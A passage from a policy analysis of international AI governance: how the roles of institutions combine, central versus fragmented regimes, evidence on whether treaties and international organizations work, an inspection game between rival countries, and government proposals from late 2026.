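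The table covers all six pairs of Stix's roles, followed by two combinations that involve the other meanings of "developer" and "investigator".

| Combination | Main benefit | Main danger | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator and analyzer | Findings reach members quickly | Members tone down findings that embarrass them | Moderate |
| Coordinator and developer of rules | Members are more willing to adopt rules they helped write | Drafts contain only what every member already accepts | Low |
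| Coordinator and inspector | Officials from other countries know how the rules work in practice | Members protect each other or stop sharing their problems | Moderate to high |
| Analyzer and developer of rules | Drafts use the latest evidence | The body favors evidence that supports its own proposals | Moderate |
| Analyzer and inspector | The analyzer gets data that companies would rather keep | People tell less to a body that can get them into trouble | Moderate |
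| Developer of rules and inspector | Inspectors know what the rule means | The body is slow to admit that its own rule is failing | Low, if someone else investigates accidents |
| Developer of technology and inspector | Inspectors have equipment and expertise | The body overlooks dangers in its own project | High |
| Inspector and accident investigator | They can share staff and evidence | The investigator may have to blame its own employer | High |

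The simplest protection for an analyzer that also drafts rules is to publish the evidence before drafting starts, so that outsiders can check whether the draft follows from the evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment went further by not recommending anything, but this left Congress with nobody to turn the office's options into a bill.

If one body does both analysis and inspection, people may be afraid to report their mistakes to it. When the FAA invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses in 1975, pilots feared that it would use the reports to punish them. The following year NASA, which had no power over pilots' licenses, took over collecting the reports and removed the names before passing anything on. The program has since received more than two million reports. An AI inspector could similarly let an outside body collect reports from engineers, though the inspector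 would still need its own legal right to documents.

An inspector that writes its own rules can do well as long as somebody else can say the rules are wrong. The EU's AI Office is a hybrid of this kind, but it is part of the European Commission, which also funds European AI projects. That makes it a little more like the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). If the European Commission helped fund a frontier model, the AI Office would have to decide whether that model was too risky to sell. A duty to publish outside experts' advice, like the one Congress imposed on the AEC in 1957, would make it harder to approve the model for the wrong reasons.

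### One AI organization or many?

Governments face a similar choice about the whole international system. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to compare a single body with a patchwork of separate ones. They used six criteria: political power, efficiency, slowness and brittleness, the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules, forum shopping, and coordination.

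A central body has advantages in political power and efficiency. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade restrictions for fear of clashing with its rules. No environmental organization has comparable authority. For years, governments working under the ozone treaty encouraged the use of HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and did not agree to phase them down until 2016. A central body is also easier to take part in, because a small country or a charity can follow one set of meetings instead of a dozen.

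A patchwork of separate institutions usually moves faster than one central body. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 percent. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38 percent cut. A central body may also fail to adapt when the problem changes, and lobbyists have to win over only one institution. But a patchwork favors powerful governments and companies, because they can send people to every forum and smaller ones can't.

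Wide membership usually means weaker rules. Negotiators gave the Paris Agreement on climate change few legal obligations so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. The United States has since left it twice. If several institutions split the roles, a powerful country can join the agreements it likes without accepting the others.

Forum shopping, which means choosing the institution most likely to give the answer one wants, can do harm or good. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialized UN agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But governments that wanted to ban landmines left a slow UN forum and agreed on a treaty in 1997. A central body makes coordination easier, but separate trade agreements merged into the WTO without one, though this took decades.

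Cihon and colleagues leave the question open. They think a well-designed central body with a manageable mandate would be good, but that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it would hinder better attempts. They also warn that centralization may solve the wrong problem if governments simply disagree. For now, they recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, work together and fill gaps.

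### Why many bodies are likelier than one

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will be governed by a regime complex instead of one central body. It gives three reasons why this suits AI. Governments need progress on several problems at once, from understanding the science to limiting military uses. The right membership also varies, since some problems require every country and others can be handled only by a few that trust each other. Finally, separate bodies can start with non-binding agreements, while a treaty for a central organization could take many years.

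By December 2026 the prediction looked right, but the outcome it describes could still be bad. The Carnegie Endowment itself calls cyberspace governance a cautionary tale, because discord among major powers has left it extremely fragmented.

One argument for a patchwork is that several bodies can back each other up, which works best when they can spot dangers independently. If three bodies each had an independent 80 percent chance of noticing a danger, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But AI governance bodies often depend on the same few companies for information. If a company hides a test result from all of them, three bodies are hardly more likely than one to notice the danger.

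### Gaps that no one owns

Bodies whose roles overlap can also leave gaps. Neither the UN panel nor WAICO covers military AI, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, but those talks don't cover, for example, an AI agent that breaks into another country's power grid. Each body had a reason to leave the subject out, but together they leave much of it uncovered. Accidents that cross borders are another gap. After the breach of Hugging Face, the UN panel could write about the causes, but no international body could demand the evidence.

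A central organization might not fill these gaps, because governments left military AI out of these mandates mostly on purpose and could leave it out of a central body's too. An easier first step would be to make somebody responsible for finding gaps. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordinating board could regularly review the results of their monitoring. Such a reviewer couldn't make anyone fill a gap, but governments could no longer assume that another body was dealing with it.

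The best number of bodies also depends on the role. Several analyzers can check each other's work, and their disagreements show where the evidence is weak. Forum shopping does more harm when there are several inspectors. If two groups of countries each had their own inspectors for frontier AI, a government could join the more lenient group, and neither group would have much reason to trust the other's findings. A single inspectorate limited to the largest AI projects would avoid this without having to coordinate, analyze or draft for the whole world. But it would be of little use unless the United States and China both admitted its inspectors.

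## Would governments join such bodies, and do such bodies change behavior?

Even if the United States and China agreed to admit inspectors, they might not change their behavior. Governments often sign treaties and join organizations without changing much at home, and researchers have tried to measure how often this happens in other fields.

### What 82 studies of treaties found

The broadest attempt to measure treaties' effects is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects, as Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail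 for the team to combine their results. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labor, so the team converted each result into a common score, the estimate's distance from zero relative to its margin of error. On average, treaties on trade and finance achieved what governments intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labor. They suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face little penalty for a breach.

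Outside trade and finance, the only design choice the team linked to better results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, perhaps because members profit from carrying them out. Treaties also seemed to do better when fewer countries negotiated them.

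The effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date a treaty was signed, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date it took legal force. Poirier thinks the negotiations themselves may change behavior, because officials, campaigners and journalists are paying attention. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties after deciding to change.

### How far to trust the review

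Countries choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from non-members before a treaty has any effect. The political scientist Jana von Stein argued that an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad mostly attracted countries that would have followed it anyway. Beth Simmons, also a political scientist, and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract such countries and still constrain them. Researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has joined.

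Changes in human rights are also hard to measure. Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014) that monitors such as Amnesty International have become stricter and better informed, so a country's rating can fall while its conduct improves. Better monitoring may therefore explain some of the apparent harm that the review attributes to human rights treaties.

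The common score has a weakness too. It shows how sure researchers can be that a treaty did something, but not how much it did, so a tiny effect in a huge study can score higher than a large effect in a small one. And the averages hide successes. *Lessons for COP30* credits the Montreal Protocol with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, although environmental treaties as a group had no measurable effect. (The same article says the 2022 review analyzed 250,000 agreements, which is roughly how many treaties exist.)

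The finding about enforcement needs similar caution, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already plan to keep. The review is good evidence that signing a treaty changes little by itself, but it can't rule out that a well-designed treaty would work in a field where most have failed. Böhmelt's *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* offers some encouragement. It found that environmental organizations that met their stated objectives between 2008 and 2018 also tended to have better environmental results.

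### Organizations that meet and achieve little

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray asked the more basic question of whether international organizations still function at all. She studied 70 economic organizations that aimed at free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. For each year, she checked whether the organization was active and whether its members traded at least as much as expected from the size of their economies, the distance between them and links such as a common language.

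An organization was "alive" in a given year if it met at least once and its members reached the expected level of trade. It was a "zombie" if it stayed active but its members traded less than expected, and "dead" if it had stopped functioning. Across all years, about 52 percent of the organizations were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead.

The share of dead organizations is low partly because Gray counted year by year in a fairly young group. *Death of international organizations* covers intergovernmental organizations of all kinds since 1815 and finds that more than a third have died.

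Gray found that organizations were more often alive when they could attract good staff and had real freedom to act. As a proxy for staff quality, she used the extra pay that American diplomats get for living in a difficult city. The Caribbean trade organization CARICOM, for example, has its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, which was fairly prosperous when CARICOM began but later became poor and violent. Consultants found that CARICOM had trouble filling senior posts and relied on staff past retirement age. But the Southeast Asian organization ASEAN counts as alive even though its secretariat is in Jakarta, where the extra pay was 25 percent.

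Trade is also an incomplete measure of success. The West African organization ECOWAS did little for trade but built what many consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. In a later brief for the United Nations University, Gray compares an organization's activity with its past record and categorizes change separately from stagnation and decline.

### Applying the evidence to AI

Each study has lessons for the four roles, some of them stronger than others:

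| Role | Lesson from the treaty review | Lesson from Gray's study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | Start with few members, and use the attention that negotiations attract | Judge it by results, such as members accepting each other's tests, because zombies hold meetings too |
| Analyzer | Publishing information may not be enough, so someone should have to respond | Hire good researchers and let them choose their questions |
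| Developer of rules | Members are likelier to follow rules they profit from | Give it staff who can help governments put the rules into practice |
| Investigator (inspector) | Oversight needs a penalty behind it | Independence has to exist in practice as well as in the founding text |

Neither study says much about accident investigators, whose recommendations can help even when nobody has broken a rule.

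These results may not apply directly to AI. Most of the treaties in the review concern what governments do, while an AI agreement would have to change the behavior of a few companies. Enforcement could be easier because there are few companies to watch, or harder because governments want their own companies to win. Many AI bodies also have no treaty, and some, like the network of testing institutes, are too informal to resemble Gray's organizations.

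Nobody has a good way to measure an AI institution's effect either, because no one can say how many serious AI incidents would have happened without it. Economists, by contrast, can estimate how much two countries would trade without an agreement. AI companies also compete for the experts such a body needs, so it might lose its best staff to them even if it is in a pleasant city.

It isn't clear which of the review's categories an AI agreement would belong to. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the success of trade treaties when discussing Trager and colleagues' plan, under which certified countries would restrict trade with uncertified ones. But adding trade restrictions to a security agreement doesn't make it a trade agreement. Members of a trade agreement usually gain by carrying it out, whereas a country that limits its most powerful AI models gives something up and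 has to hope that its rivals do the same.

### Why governments join or stay out

Governments usually have to give up more at each step from coordinator to analyzer, developer and investigator. A coordinator needs delegates and whatever information its members choose to share. An analyzer may publish findings that embarrass a member, and a developer of rules may put pressure on a member to change its laws. An investigator needs access to sites and records, and other governments can use its findings to justify sanctions.

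However, governments also care about who runs a body and what their rivals do in return. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel even though the panel can only write reports. But it accepted Soviet inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty because it could send its own to the Soviet Union.

Rewards, such as the IAEA's technical help or access to foreign markets, can change a government's decision as well.

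Suppose two rival countries, Arden and Belmar, lead the world in AI and face the same choice as before, whether to keep a promise to hold back risky models until outsiders have tested them. The payoffs are also the same. Each country gets 3 if both keep the promise and 2 if both race. If one cheats undetected, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

Now add inspectors. If they catch a cheat in time, the agreement collapses and both countries go back to racing, which gives each 2. Inspection also has a cost, because foreigners may learn a country's secrets. If inspectors catch 75 percent of cheats and the loss of secrets costs each country 0.5, Arden can expect the following, assuming Belmar keeps its promise:

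- Keeping the promise: 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.
- Joining and cheating: (25% × 4) + (75% × 2) − 0.5 = 2.
- Staying out: 2.

Arden should join and keep its promise. Small changes in the numbers can reverse that result:

| Situation | Keep the promise | Join and cheat | Stay out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors catch 75% of cheats; secrets cost 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Inspectors catch 25% of cheats; secrets cost 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
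| Inspectors catch 75% of cheats; secrets cost 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| The same, but honest members also get market access worth 1 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 2 |

When inspectors catch only a quarter of cheats, countries gain by cheating, and Belmar has good reason not to sign. When inspections reveal too many secrets, both countries stay out even if the inspectors are good at catching cheats. Market access can solve that problem because it makes up for the lost secrets, and a country caught cheating loses that access.

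The same reward may not persuade a country that is well ahead to join. If Arden expects to win the race and values that at 3.5, it stays out in all four cases. Under the high cost of secrecy, the reward would have to be worth more than 1.75 for Arden to join, but a leader already has much of the technology that others could offer.

Fear of an accident has the opposite effect. If both governments valued racing at only 1 because of the danger, they would accept even the inspections that expose secrets worth 1.25, because keeping the promise would still give them 1.75. An analyzer with convincing evidence of danger could therefore help an inspector get its first members.

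Better verification technology could also help, by detecting more violations or exposing fewer secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that most specific verification methods are not yet mature, but that effective ones could encourage governments to reach agreements.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

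Guests at the UN meeting asked for more than most governments have offered. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted rapid incident reporting and common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for governments to verify what frontier models can do.

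These requests would need a coordinator to share reports, a developer to write the standards and an inspector to verify compliance. The law already bans developing biological weapons, with or without AI, so Amodei's ban would add little without the inspections that the current treaty lacks. Altman and Amodei also have a commercial interest in common standards, which would bind their competitors too, but that doesn't make the standards a bad idea.

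The United States rejected new institutions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that he did not think worries about control justified pausing AI's development or restricting it with new global structures. Instead, he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits of American technology.

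The American position allows for the technical network of testing institutes and for agreements with individual countries, such as the AI incident channel with China, but it creates no new body in any of the four roles. By offering its technology directly, the United States also keeps control of access to it, which an international organization could otherwise offer as a reward for joining.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported international cooperation but objected to exclusive blocs. According to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he said that countries should be free to choose their AI technology and that forcing them to take sides would split technical standards and harm smaller countries. He called for open-source AI, better regulation and emergency response, and for humans to keep the final say over military AI.

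Fu took a similar position in November. In Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he urged support for the UN as the main channel for governing technology and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far. China's proposals would mainly strengthen coordinators, at the UN and through the World AI Cooperation Organization, and perhaps create an emergency responder.

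The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China might therefore support an inspector, but accepting oversight in general is much easier than opening its laboratories to foreign inspectors. If the Security Council had to impose the penalties, China and the United States could each veto any penalty against itself.

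### What other governments want

Developing countries mostly want a say in the rules and access to the technology. The UN's AI Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN for its 2024 final report. It found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, belonged to none of them, while seven belonged to all of them. Interest in AI has grown quickly. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022.

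At the Global Dialogue in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries build AI skills, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). The network would coordinate training, and the fund would distribute benefits, a role outside Stix's four.

The demand for representation conflicts with the evidence that small groups negotiate more effective treaties. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) leaves the balance between global representation and the interests of leading AI countries to future research. A few powerful countries could write the first rules and invite everyone else later, as the founders of the Financial Action Task Force did, but developing countries want to avoid this kind of arrangement.

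Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain wanted a single set of global safety standards. Britain hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue this. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the UK Prime Minister's Office released on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

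The compact would mainly strengthen the G20 as a developer of rules. It could also lead to the creation of an inspector, depending on who does the independent checks and whether companies can refuse them. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could insist on a weaker text. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Britain would be more persuasive if it already required independent checks at home.

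France got a more modest agreement on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

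The Paris Call mostly strengthens coordination, and it could help analyzers if companies give outside testers good access. The record of other voluntary agreements is not encouraging. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a code to discourage rich countries from recruiting too many health workers from poor ones. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* asked people familiar with the policies of four rich countries about its effects. After four years, most said their country had made no significant policy changes as a direct result of the code. The answers had been much the same after eleven months. One advantage of the Paris Call is that some of the companies whose behavior matters have signed it themselves. Their incident alerts over the next year will be an early test of whether it changes what they do.

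The most ambitious request is Guterres's call in November for a framework that would include every country and be ready within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The framework would first need a developer of rules and later an inspector to provide the independent oversight he asked for. Guterres is stepping down, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The UN needed almost a year just to settle the terms of the Global Dialogue.

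The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who supports it | Role it would create or strengthen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared technology and separate agreements | United States | No new body |
| AI governance centered on the UN | China | Coordinator; possibly an emergency responder |
| More representation, training and funding | Many developing countries | Coordinator; distributor of benefits |
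| Manchester Compact | Britain | Developer of rules; possibly an inspector |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Coordinator; analyzer where companies allow outside tests |
| Global framework within a year | Guterres | Developer of rules, then an inspector |

### Better to strengthen the old institutions?

In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argue that competition between states, disagreement over priorities and poorly functioning international institutions stand in the way of serious cooperation, and that an ambitious new organization would face the same obstacles. They would rather governments give existing bodies more capacity and make them work together better, so that progress in one area can support progress in another.

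This argument is convincing for coordinators and analyzers. The OECD already has staff, members and some influence on AI law, and the UN panel could do more with a steady budget. But Gray's results only partly support the worry that new bodies weaken old ones. Staff and autonomy mattered in her study, while the number of competing organizations in a region had no clear link to whether an organization was alive.

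The argument is much weaker for investigators. No existing international body has the right to inspect a frontier AI company or demand its records after an accident, so governments would have to create that power. They could give it to an existing organization, but this would require a new agreement, and members would argue over sovereignty and secrecy as much as they would for a new body.

Governments sometimes combine the two approaches. After the 1973 oil embargo, a group of industrialized countries wanted protection from another crisis and needed a way to share oil in an emergency. In November 1974 they set up the International Energy Agency as an autonomous body within the OECD. This meant the agency didn't have to build everything from scratch, but it still had its own members and binding obligations, including a duty to keep emergency oil stocks.

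A similar arrangement for frontier AI would need a suitable host. The OECD could support a group of like-minded countries, but China is not a member. The UN includes both China and the United States, but the American government has just told the Security Council that it doesn't want new global structures at the UN.
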